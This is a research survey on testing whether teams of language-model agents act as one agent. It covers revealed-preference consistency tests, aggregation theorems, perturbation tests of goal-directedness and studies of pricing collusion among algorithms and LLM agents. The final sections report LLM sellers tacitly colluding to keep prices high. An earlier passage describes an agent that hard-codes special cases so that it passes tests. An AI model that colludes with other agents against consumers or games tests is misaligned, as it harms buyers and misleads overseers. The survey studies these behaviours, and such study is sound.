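Chen and colleagues ran the first GARP test of a language model, on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is now several generations old. The model divided 100 points between two goods at 25 different prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. Over 100 repetitions of each task, the average index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for 347 people given similar tasks.

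The high scores depended on how the choices were presented. When Chen and colleagues stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, the average score for sharing money with a stranger fell from 0.997 to 0.698. Offering 11 fixed bundles instead of a free choice lowered the average for food from 0.999 to 0.780. Andrews recommends describing the same budget in several ways and counting any resulting contradictions. This is a sensible precaution for a team too, because its members may describe a budget to one another in different words.

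*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the budget tasks with four later models. The table gives the average index for choices between risky assets.

| Model | One question at a time | All 25 questions at once | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
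| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |

The two larger models were almost perfectly consistent in every format, while the consistency of the two small ones depended on the format. When the researchers asked one question at a time, they included the earlier questions and answers in the prompt, so a model could have stayed consistent by following the pattern of its earlier answers. To test whether a team's preferences persist without those reminders, an experimenter would have to clear the members' memory between purchases.

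Two studies had conflicting results on whether roles affect consistency, which matters for teams because their members usually have different roles. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave OpenAI's o1-mini the role of a biotechnology expert or an economist. The average index was 0.127 for the biotechnology expert and 0.298 for the economist, compared with 0.916 and 0.850 for two control agents without a specialism. Wang and colleagues assigned occupations with lists of typical tasks and found no significant effect on any of their four models.

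Wang and colleagues' result is more convincing than Wen's. Wen's controls also violated GARP often, with 99 and 70 violations recorded in 100 repetitions each. Wen also lists an average of 0.873 for GPT-3.5, citing Chen and colleagues, who reported at least 0.997 in their main experiment. An index of 0.127 means that budgets would have to shrink by 87% to remove the contradictions. Even random spending would normally score much higher, so an error in recording or scoring the answers seems possible. But the two studies used different models, and a role might still affect some of them.

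Two newer models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, failed a different and much larger test. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, asked them to choose from menus drawn from 18 Apple Watches. The 8,807 menus included every menu of two or three watches and a 3% sample of the menus of each larger size. Each model answered 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order.

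Chang and colleagues applied the mixture model to menus of any size, testing whether any mix of fixed rankings could produce the results. Under the mixture model, adding a watch to a menu can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen. If an AI model picks one watch 40% of the time from a menu of two and 55% of the time after a third is added, no mix of rankings can explain it. The full test checks many such conditions together.

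Both models failed the test, with p-values of 0.000. GPT-6 Luna's choice frequencies were a distance of 13.4 (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 14.8) from the nearest frequencies that a mix of rankings could produce, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's were 7.2 away (5.5 to 9.0). With so many answers, the test can detect small departures from such a mix, so the p-values don't show that either model chose erratically. The results also don't show that models have become less consistent since GPT-4o, because choosing a watch from a menu is a different task from dividing a budget.

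All of these results are for single models. No published study appears to have applied a GARP or random-utility test to the joint choices of a team of language-model agents. Wang and colleagues suggest multi-agent settings for future work. A team of consistent models might not be consistent, because combining consistent preferences can produce inconsistent ones.

### What a pass leaves open

A team can pass this test even when its members pursue different goals. Suppose the coder and the reviewer each control half of the budget instead of taking turns. The coder still spends 20% of its half on testing, and the reviewer 80%. Together they always spend half of the total on testing and half on features, whatever the prices. A single buyer that valued the two equally could do the same, so the index is 1 no matter which budgets are used or how many. The members' different spending would be visible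 in the log of who bought what.

A pass does not show planning either, because a script that spends half of every budget on each good also scores 1 without comparing any bundles. Chen and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 bought less of a good when its relative price rose, but the script does that too, since half the budget buys less at a higher price. Their estimates suggest that GPT-3.5 also moved its spending towards the cheaper good, which the script never does.

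Consistency over 25 purchases is also weak evidence that the team has a lasting goal. A team might favour testing throughout one batch and features throughout the next, and pass both times. The experimenter can check for this by pooling batches from different days. Coherent preferences can also be terrible, as Andrews emphasises. Andrews proposes using the shortfall in the index as a penalty in training. If developers did so, a high score might show only that the training had worked on this kind of question.

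Failing the test does not prove that a team is divided, because a single person can fail it too. Dembo and colleagues analysed the choices of 154 people who divided money among three assets at many different prices, and only 20 of them were perfectly consistent. The index for a team therefore needs a benchmark, such as the scores of its members when each spends the whole budget alone.

Economists studying households make a similar comparison between individuals and groups. *It's complicated* (2026) uses revealed preference to test whether people have the same preferences when single as when living in a couple. The comparison is easier with AI agents because an experimenter can run the same reviewer alone and in a team on identical budgets. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences* (2024) shows how to use the members' separate actions as well as their total. It proves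 that conditions similar to GARP, applied to each member's actions, determine whether the group's joint behaviour could maximise the sum of its members' utilities.

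## Can a group be coherent without a single utility function?

Three agents can each have consistent preferences and still make cyclic choices as a team. For example, the planner, coder and reviewer from the previous section rank three designs ABC, BCA and CAB. If they decide by majority vote, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

If the team starts with A and will pay 1 unit of its budget for each change it prefers, it will switch to C, then to B, then back to A. It will then have the design it started with and 3 fewer units. Its choice also depends on the order of voting. The team picks C if A faces B first and the winner faces C, but it picks A if B faces C first and the winner faces A.

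The voting rule, rather than the members, causes the inconsistency. Suppose each agent gives 2 points to its favourite design, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and the team adds up the points after multiplying the planner's by 1.5. A then scores 4, B 3.5 and C 3, so the same agents produce a consistent group ranking. A team that votes can also pass a consistency test by luck, since only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of three rankings produce a cycle.

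### Consistent members, inconsistent judgments

Groups can also contradict themselves about facts. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which a defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
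| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, which the three colleagues at the Chicago airport also faced. A long-running team can face it even if it never votes on related questions at the same time. List and Pettit imagine a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending.

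They prove that the problem is not specific to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete, consistent and logically closed group judgments if it

- accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments,
- treats all members alike, and
- decides every proposition in the same way, based only on what members think of that proposition.

Real groups get round the theorem by giving up one of these requirements. They can let one member decide, vote only on the conditions and deduce the verdict, or leave some questions open. With three propositions, requiring a majority of more than two-thirds prevents contradictions, but a team of three then needs unanimity. Simple majority voting also avoids contradictions if the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. An odd-numbered group then always agrees with its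 middle member.

A team may therefore pass a consistency test because its members' views happened to line up. The experimenter can check this by giving the members evidence that divides them the same way the three judges were divided.

### When utilities add up

John Harsanyi's aggregation theorem (1955) gives conditions under which a group must have a utility function that adds up its members' utilities:

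- Every member maximises expected utility.
- So does the group.
- They all assign the same probabilities to events.
- If every member is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group.

The group's utility for an outcome *x* is then

*U*(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*) + constant,

where *u*ᵢ is member *i*'s utility function and *w*ᵢ is a fixed weight. The last condition makes the group's expected utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. All of these are averages over the same probabilities, which forces the dependence to be linear. If the group must also prefer whatever all its members prefer, it can't give every member a weight of zero or below.

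The theorem can't show that a team is one agent, because it assumes that the group maximises expected utility. The voting team respects unanimous preferences but has no utility function to decompose. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the weights stay the same when members' utilities change. Mongin (1994) takes up Amartya Sen's objection that a proper foundation for adding up utilities should keep them the same. In a software team, new instructions to the reviewer might change its influence as well as its preferences.

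It is just as hard to assume that a group's members share probabilities. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) adapts a story from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler about two gentlemen considering a duel. Each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. The first assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing, so his expected utility from fighting is 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10. The second assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing, so his is 0.85. Not fighting is worth 0 to both, so both want to fight.

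A group that averages the two men's utilities and probabilities gives each man a 50% chance of winning. It assigns a utility of 0.5 to a win by the first man and −2 to a win by the second, so the duel's expected utility is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.75 and the group refuses it. Both men want the duel only because they disagree about who would win. Gilboa and colleagues therefore require the group to follow a unanimous preference only when the outcome depends on events whose probabilities the members agree on. They prove that, under this condition, the group's utilities and probabilities are both weighted averages of its members'.

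Dietrich shows that such a group can still contradict itself when it learns something. The second man is confident mostly because he thinks he might have the better weapon. Suppose both men learn that he doesn't. If the group updates its earlier average belief by Bayes' rule, the duel is worth 0.08, so the group should fight. If the men update first and the group then averages their beliefs, the duel is worth −0.19, so the group should refuse.

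Multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them removes the conflict. With equal weights, the group takes the square root of the product of the two men's probabilities for each possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Both routes then give the duel a value of 0.01. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions and with more than two possible states of the world, a group that is rational in this full sense must add its members' utilities and multiply their probabilities. A consistency test for a team should therefore include some runs in which members receive news partway through.

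### Dividing the budget

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when many consumers buy as one, however they divide their money. Every consumer must spend an extra unit of money in the same way. In symbols, the most utility that consumer *i* can get at prices *p* with budget *m* must take the form

*v*ᵢ(*p*, *m*) = *a*ᵢ(*p*) + *b*(*p*)*m*,

where *a*ᵢ can differ between consumers but *b* is the same for all.

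The coder who spends 20% of any budget on testing and the reviewer who spends 80% violate Gorman's condition. If they share 100 units equally, the team spends 50 on testing. If the coder controls 80 of the units, the team spends 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 32, and if the reviewer controls 80, it spends 68. The pair looked like a single buyer in the previous section only because each always controlled half the money. The condition is a poor default assumption for a team because developers usually give agents different roles so that they attend to different things.

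A simple experiment is therefore to change who controls the budget while keeping the total fixed. Economists have looked for the same effect in households. In *Income and Outcomes*, Browning, Bourguignon and colleagues (1994) found that among Canadian couples without children, spending on each partner depended significantly on the partners' relative incomes.

### Does a couple act as one buyer?

Household studies are the closest precedent for testing a team. Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori (1998) tested single people and couples separately, using Canadian household budget surveys. A buyer with one utility function must respond symmetrically to price changes. Suppose the price of fuel rises by a cent and the buyer gets just enough money to be as well off as before. The change in the amount of clothing bought must equal the change in the amount of fuel bought when the price of clothing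 rises by a cent instead, with the buyer compensated in the same way. *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2009) reports that Browning and Chiappori rejected the single-buyer model for couples but not for single people.

They then tested a collective model, in which each partner has a utility function and the two bargain efficiently. Efficiency means that no affordable alternative would make one partner better off without making the other worse off. The couple acts as if it maximised

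*U*₁ + *μU*₂,

where *μ* is the second partner's bargaining weight. If *μ* never changes, this sum is a single utility function and the couple is indistinguishable from one buyer. If prices or incomes change *μ*, the couple's responses to prices can be asymmetric, but only in a restricted way, because bargaining power affects purchases through a single number. The couples' spending was compatible with this model.

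These tests assumed particular formulas for preferences, so a wrong formula could have caused the rejection. Cherchye and colleagues avoided this problem by using GARP, which needs no formula. They tested 108 single people and 148 couples from a Russian survey, all employed, using each household's purchases of 21 kinds of goods in eight rounds between 1994 and 2003. None of the single people violated GARP, but 31 couples (21%) did. All 148 couples passed the test of the collective model.

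The difference between singles and couples is good evidence that something about living together causes the GARP violations. With so many goods and so few rounds, only about 13% of couples spending at random would have violated GARP. At that rate, about 14 of the singles would have violated it, but none did. The real couples violated it more often than couples spending at random would have, so their violations are probably not just noise.

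The collective model's success is much weaker evidence. In its most permissive version, either partner may control all the money in any round. If all 148 couples had spent at random, there would have been only a 7.5% chance of at least one failing. A stricter version is more informative. It requires one partner to control 40% of the spending and the other 60% in every round, though they may swap. No real couple failed this version, whereas a sample of couples spending at random would have included at least one failure 96% of the time.

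Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2007), in *The Collective Model of Household Consumption*, had derived the conditions for such tests. The general model can fail only with at least three goods and three purchases, so a team that chooses between just testing and features can never fail it. For a pair of agents, this pattern would be a failure:

| Prices of testing, features and documentation | What the pair buys | Cost of the purchase | Cost of one unit of each of the other two goods |
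|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1 | 1 testing | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 1 | 1 feature | 3 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 1 documentation | 3 | 2 |

If both agents preferred testing to the feature, they would not have bought the feature when it cost three times as much. The same reasoning applies to every pair of goods, so the agents must rank the three in opposite orders. Suppose the feature comes in the middle for both. One agent then ranks testing first and the other ranks documentation first. They could have bought both for less than the price of the feature, so buying the feature was inefficient.

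Adding a third agent removes the contradiction, because each agent could have a different favourite and could have been in charge of one purchase. For larger teams, the test needs more goods and more purchases to rule out efficient bargaining.

### Committees with vetoes

Some groups have no complete set of preferences but still can't be tricked into wasting resources. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* describes a committee of two that chooses pizza toppings and changes its order only if both members agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushrooms, so the committee keeps whichever of the two it already has. Nobody can charge it for a series of trades that ends where it began, because it won't swap one topping for the other.

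Wentworth argues that a committee with vetoes can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if it lowers no member's utility. A financial market is a larger example. Traders accept only trades that suit them, but the market's total holdings at given prices depend on how wealth is distributed among them, which depends on past trades. The software team's divided budget works the same way.

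The argument depends on the veto. The team that votes by majority can lose money in a cycle, even though its members are just as consistent as the committee's. In another case, from a comment under the essay, the mushroom lover can sabotage any pizza without mushrooms, and a committee that starts with pepperoni ends up with plain cheese.

Wentworth later abandoned the conclusion. In *Why Not Subagents?*, two people called John and David again choose pizza by unanimous agreement, with these utilities:

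| | Cheese | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so they can gain by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes. A random draw decides whether John gives up his veto and whether David gives up his. They choose the odds so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall effect is that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. If this happens in 10% of cases, each gains 0.1 in expected utility.

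The same trick works whenever a group prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. Once no such trio remains, a utility function can represent the remaining gaps as ties. By this standard, the original pizza committee was a poor counterexample. Its only gap was between pepperoni and mushrooms, so a utility function that scores them equally fits its choices.

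The reply also makes demanding assumptions. It assumes that the members can make binding agreements, expect the same offers, and agree on how to share the gains. It also assumes that they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. *Why Not Subagents?* suggests that this combination makes sense if a designer or a training process shapes the preferences beforehand.

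An experimenter can test the disagreement by giving a team of language-model agents vetoes and running the team with and without a script that enforces any agreement they make. If the reply is right, the team should refuse fewer mutually beneficial packages of changes with the script. If the gaps remain, the obstacle is probably bargaining or differing beliefs.

If the members' preferences are incomplete, the group's can be too. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon represent such a group by a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. Kurata and Nakamura (2026) reach a related result in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* by requiring the group to respect agreement even when some members reserve judgment. In their model, every combination of the members' possible utility functions has a corresponding weighted sum for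 the group.

### Pooling beliefs into a higher-level agent

In Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, beliefs and preferences are the same thing. An agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the more probability it gives an outcome, the more it favours it. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of that probability, as in the usual training objective for language models. Adding up the members' utilities with weights *β*ᵢ that sum to 1, and converting the total back into probabilities, gives the logarithmic pool

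*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) Π *P*ᵢ(*o*)^*β*ᵢ,

where *P*ᵢ(*o*) is member *i*'s probability for outcome *o* and *Z* makes the total 1. This is the same multiplication of beliefs that Dietrich's theorem requires. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

E_*P*[log *P*ᵢ] > E_*P*ᵢ[log *P*ᵢ].

All members can gain at once if there are at least three outcomes. Suppose two coders each give 90% to a working program. The first gives 8% to a rewrite in its favourite language and 2% to a rewrite in the second coder's favourite, and the second coder swaps those two percentages. With equal weights, the pool gives 91.8% to the working program and 4.1% to each rewrite. Each coder's expected utility rises from −0.375 to −0.360, because the group is more likely than either coder alone to produce the working program, which both favour.

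This is impossible with only two outcomes. The group's probability lies between the two members', so pooling either helps one member and hurts the other, or hurts both. Nor can everyone gain from a linear pool, which averages the members' probabilities. Lee and colleagues compare linear pooling to letting a randomly chosen member decide. In the example, it would lower each coder's expected utility to −0.417.

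For some groups of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. Suppose one coder gives three designs probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 10%, 80% and 10%. Every pool makes each coder's favourite design less likely than that coder alone would have made it.

Lee and colleagues also prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be written as a logarithmic pool of any number of different subagents, and they say that these subagents need not correspond to identifiable parts of a network. Finding a set of subagents that reproduces a team's behaviour is therefore no evidence that those subagents exist. The experimenter has to measure each member's distribution separately, fix the weights, and then predict what the team will do.

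That prediction can be distinctive when members disagree strongly. Suppose each of two agents, working alone, picks a compromise design half the time, its own favourite 49% of the time and the other agent's favourite 1% of the time. If an agent chosen at random decides for the team, the team will pick the compromise in 50% of runs. A logarithmic pool with equal weights predicts 78%. A match would show that the members combine their tendencies in this way, but not that they all benefit. In this example, both agents are worse off by Lee and colleagues' measure.

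### Telling the cases apart

For the software team, the most useful experiments change how the members make decisions but keep the available options the same. The experimenter should first ask each member, in isolation, what it prefers.

| Change | One utility function | Efficient bargaining | No stable group preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices change, but control of the budget doesn't | Purchases satisfy GARP | Purchases satisfy GARP unless prices affect bargaining power | Purchases often violate GARP |
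| Control of the budget moves from the coder to the reviewer | No change | Purchases move towards what the reviewer wants | Purchases may change with no consistent direction |
| The team can switch to something every member prefers | It switches | It switches | It may refuse |
| The team considers the same options in a different order | No change | No change | Its choice may change |

The test in the second row best distinguishes a single utility function from bargaining, because a pair with fixed bargaining weights passes every other test in the table. The change should be large, since a small one may not affect who gets their way. The test in the third row also detects a team whose members share a goal but fail to coordinate, like the two coders stuck on the old version of the interface.

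A veto committee's choices never cycle, but they depend on where it starts, and without binding agreements it may turn down a package of changes that would benefit everyone. It therefore doesn't fit neatly into any column. An experimenter can detect such a committee by starting the team from different designs and offering it the same alternatives each time.

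## Does the team still reach its goal when something is changed?

Moving control of the budget from one member to another shows whose preferences count, and other changes can show whether the team has a goal at all. In a perturbation test, an experimenter changes the task, the members or the surroundings and checks whether the system still pursues the same goal. Philosophers of biology look for two signs of goal-directedness. Persistence is getting back on course after a disturbance, and plasticity is reaching the same end from different starting points. Somebody walking to a station shows persistence by going round a closed road, and plasticity by getting there from a different hotel the next day.

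Researchers can learn little from a success alone about how a system achieved it. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, give the example of two agents that each fix a bug and pass all the tests. One has corrected the underlying fault, while the other has written special cases for the failing inputs. Researchers can tell the two fixes apart by testing them on new inputs. Cherep and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate AI agents this way more generally, by changing the environment and observing how the agents' behaviour changes. They add that researchers lack a systematic way to do this for several agents that adapt to one another.

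### Five changes to the software team

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether the team is best described as one agent that wants to deliver working features, four agents that each want a high score of their own, or a fixed workflow. These descriptions give different predictions for each change.

| Change | One agent | Four separate agents | Fixed workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer tells only the second coder that the goal has changed | The news spreads and all four change course | The coder changes its own work if that raises its score | The others carry on with the old plan |
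| The test server goes down | Whoever has time finds another way to test all the code | Each coder finds a way to test its own code | Drafts wait for the server |
| The reviewer disappears | The others share out the reviewing | Reviewing happens only if it raises somebody's score | Drafts wait for a review |
| The planner can no longer message the second coder | The plan reaches the coder through another member | The coder does whatever raises its own score | The coder waits or follows the old plan |
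| The first coder wastes part of the budget | The others drop the least valuable work | The others hurry to spend what is left | The others spend as before until the money runs out |

Changing the goal is informative only if the new goal requires different work. If the customer asks for a faster version of the same program, the team may deliver it by doing what it always does. It's also better for the experimenter to tell a member whose role doesn't include passing on news, because a workflow in which the planner rewrites everyone's tasks will pass on any news the planner receives.

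Blocking the team's usual route raises a similar problem. If the instructions say what to do when the test server is down, a fixed workflow will cope as well as a single agent would. The obstacle should therefore be something the designer did not plan for. The members must still have the tools and permissions to get round it, because without them even a perfectly unified team would fail.

Removing a member takes away its abilities as well as its place in the team. Replacing it with an equally able newcomer keeps those abilities in the team and tests whether coordination depends on habits that particular members have built up together. The experimenter can give the newcomer the same instructions and documents as the member it replaces, but none of that member's memory of earlier runs.

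An experimenter who cuts a communication channel should leave at least one other route for the information. If the second coder can't hear from anybody, it can't know the plan, so its idleness isn't evidence about the team's goal. If it can still exchange messages with the first coder, the experimenter can check whether the plan reaches it through the first coder without anyone being told to forward it.

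When the experimenter forces a deviation, the predictions can be numerical. Suppose three features use 50, 30 and 20 units of the budget and are worth 10, 5 and 4 points to the customer. The team has 100 units, enough for all three, but the experimenter makes the first coder waste 30. With the remaining 70, a single agent would build the first and third features, for 14 points. A workflow that builds them in order would finish the first and run out of budget during the second, for 10 points. Separate agents racing to finish their own features might complete the second and third and leave too little for the first, for 9 points.

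### Allowing for lost ability

A team that delivers less after a change may have stopped pursuing its goal, or it may be doing its best with less. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two for single agents by comparing what a model achieves with what its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

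In one task from Everitt and colleagues, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a typical error of 10%, so measuring each block several times helps. Everitt and colleagues first test how well the model can measure by asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size about every block and stacks the two that seem tallest. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 cm on average. If the simulated agent reaches 17 cm and the model builds 16 cm, the model has achieved half of the possible gain over random stacking, so its score is 0.5.

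Most of the eight models tested, all from early 2025 or before, did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

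Two of the tasks include disturbances. In one, the model builds two towers of nearly equal height while the environment replaces 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. No model did this perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built as well during the full task as when somebody else had chosen the design. In the other, a tower of 15 blocks collapses when it reaches a certain height, and the model can rebuild it or give up. Except for the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more were also more goal-directed on the main tasks.

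The same correction would work for the software team. Suppose the full team delivers 6 features when its members' abilities would allow 8. If random work delivers none, the team scores 0.75. Without the reviewer, it delivers 3. If the remaining members could have delivered 4 at best, the score is still 0.75 and the team is pursuing the goal as well as before. If they could have delivered 6, the score has fallen to 0.5. To estimate the best possible result, the experimenter would test each member alone at planning, coding and reviewing, then simulate the best way of dividing the work.

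This method assumes that the model understands how the small tasks fit together. That is a stronger assumption for a team, because its members may each be capable and willing but not know who should take over the reviewing. A high score doesn't prove unity either, because four separate agents would also get one if their individual scores happened to reward the right work.

### Reading the agent's map and plan

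An agent may also miss its goal because it has mistaken beliefs. Arghal and colleagues looked for such beliefs inside the language model that walked through grids. Swapping its starting square and its goal did not significantly change how well it did, which is a sign of plasticity. In another test, two routes were equally short and one contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67% of runs and reached the goal in 71%, compared with 76% when there was no key. With about 100 runs of each kind, this gap could easily be chance.

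A small neural network was trained to recover the agent's picture of the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% on average would have been correct on the recovered one, though some of those matches must be coincidences because there are only four possible moves. Overall, the real grid predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the recovered grid did.

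They also recovered the agent's plans by using a second network to predict its moves from its activity just before it began to reason. The network got the next move right 42% of the time and the next five moves right 7% of the time, compared with 25% and 0.1% for random guessing. When it used activity from after the agent had reasoned, it got the next move right 66% of the time but was worse at predicting five or more moves.

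None of this establishes that the agent uses the map. Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they did this in every layer at once. Replacing the activity in just one layer, at the places where they had read the map, had no effect.

Maps like these could help explain why a team failed to recover. If both coders write the same module after the planner disappears, the experimenter could check whether each coder's activity represents the module as unassigned. If so, the coders may share a goal but lack information. If each coder's activity represents the other as already working on the module, missing information is a poor explanation for the duplicated work.

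### Two sellers and a monopolist

Researchers have taken perturbation tests of groups furthest with pricing algorithms. In the standard set-up, two sellers offer similar products and each chooses a price in every period. If each plays a best response to the other's current price, both charge 1.47. A monopolist who owned both would charge 1.92. A common score places the actual price between these two:

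score = (actual price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

Two separate, short-sighted agents would score 0, and a single agent would score 1. Researchers also calculate the score from profits.

Emilio Calvano and colleagues published the best-known experiment in 2020. Their sellers used Q-learning, in which an algorithm keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for each price, given both sellers' last prices, and corrects the table by trial and error. The sellers' profits settled about 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although nobody had programmed them to cooperate. The researchers then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period. The other seller cut its price too, and both prices gradually returned to the old level. The researchers interpreted this response as punishment, with each seller keeping its price high because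 undercutting would start a price war.

Even on that interpretation, the two sellers are not one agent. A monopolist has no reason to start a price war with itself, and would put both prices back up as soon as the forced cut ended. Separate agents use punishment to keep one another cooperating. High joint profit is therefore weak evidence that a team is one agent, because a cartel and a monopolist can charge the same price and still respond differently to the same disturbance.

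In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) doubt that there is any punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market, and the pairs reached an average score of 0.67. They then switched off learning and forced one seller in each pair to cut its price, which had the familiar effect. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, on average to about the competitive level, and in 1,006 pairs both sellers returned to their old prices, usually within a few periods.

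But a forced price rise had much the same effect, with the rival cutting its price in 960 pairs. That alone doesn't rule out punishment, since the rival's pricing rule might be to punish any departure from the usual price. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) mentions a result by Epivent and Lambin in which algorithms punished price rises even after learning to charge less than the competitive price. A cartel would have no reason to punish those rises.

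Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a simpler explanation for the recovery. Each seller had 15 possible prices, so there were 225 combinations of last prices. In 914 of the pairs, all of them eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the sellers would have recovered from any disturbance. Even pairs whose tables contained random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained pairs. The trained pairs were also faster, taking about 5 periods instead of 14.

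Two further tests are stronger evidence against the punishment explanation. A punishment that works should make undercutting unprofitable. The one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best possible response to the partner's fixed rule, which the sellers had never tried, would have raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each seller with an opponent programmed to keep its price high until somebody undercut it and then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it.

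Replacing a seller had the largest effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired sellers from different training runs, the average score fell from 0.67 to 0.13. Each seller had learned to deal with one particular partner and did poorly with a new one, even though the new one had been trained the same way. Agents with a common goal should do much better with an able newcomer, at least if they can adapt. These sellers could not adapt because learning was turned off. Calvano and colleagues had made the same swap with learning on, and profits fell to about 20% of the way to the monopoly level before partly recovering.

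### Coordination or failed learning?

After a small forced cut, both sellers lower their prices further before recovering. Supporters of the punishment interpretation cite this as evidence, because a system that was just drifting back to its usual price might be expected to go straight there. However, the rival's price also fell below its usual level after a forced rise, so such a dip can occur without any undercutting to punish.

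The disagreement is partly about how to define collusion. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) contrasts two definitions. Joseph Harrington requires a scheme of rewards and punishments, while Ibrahim Abada and colleagues emphasise that high prices harm consumers whatever produces them. By the second definition, the Q-learning sellers collude even if they have only failed to find a better strategy.

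High prices don't require punishment. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes them arising between algorithms with too little memory to make threats. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at high prices permanently without any punishment, and warns that tests for punishment would miss this.

The evidence now favours failed learning for simple Q-learning sellers, but it comes mostly from one market and one kind of algorithm. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs of sellers until their behaviour was stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the gain from the best response shrank to 10.4%. Sellers that can reason about their rivals might behave quite differently.

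### Sellers that use language models

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 agents set prices. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and wrote plans for its next turn. The agents' instructions were to seek long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, but prices settled above the competitive level. In a rerun with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

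Fish and colleagues rewound their runs to an early period, replaced one agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose a price again, rather than forcing a price cut. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. These effects are small when the monopoly price is 0.92 above cost, and the researchers had also erased the agent's other notes, which may have affected its price. But the two kinds of sentence moved the price in opposite directions, which indicates that the content of the plans mattered. This suggests that the prospect of a price war helps keep prices up, as it would for two separate agents but not for a monopolist.

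The method would suit the software team because it compares two continuations of the same run. An experimenter could save a run halfway through, change the first coder's notes in one copy, and see whether the other three members respond.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, varied the sellers, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They set up a separate market for each combination of sellers rather than changing a market that was already running.

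| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more price data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning seller that no longer learns | 2% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
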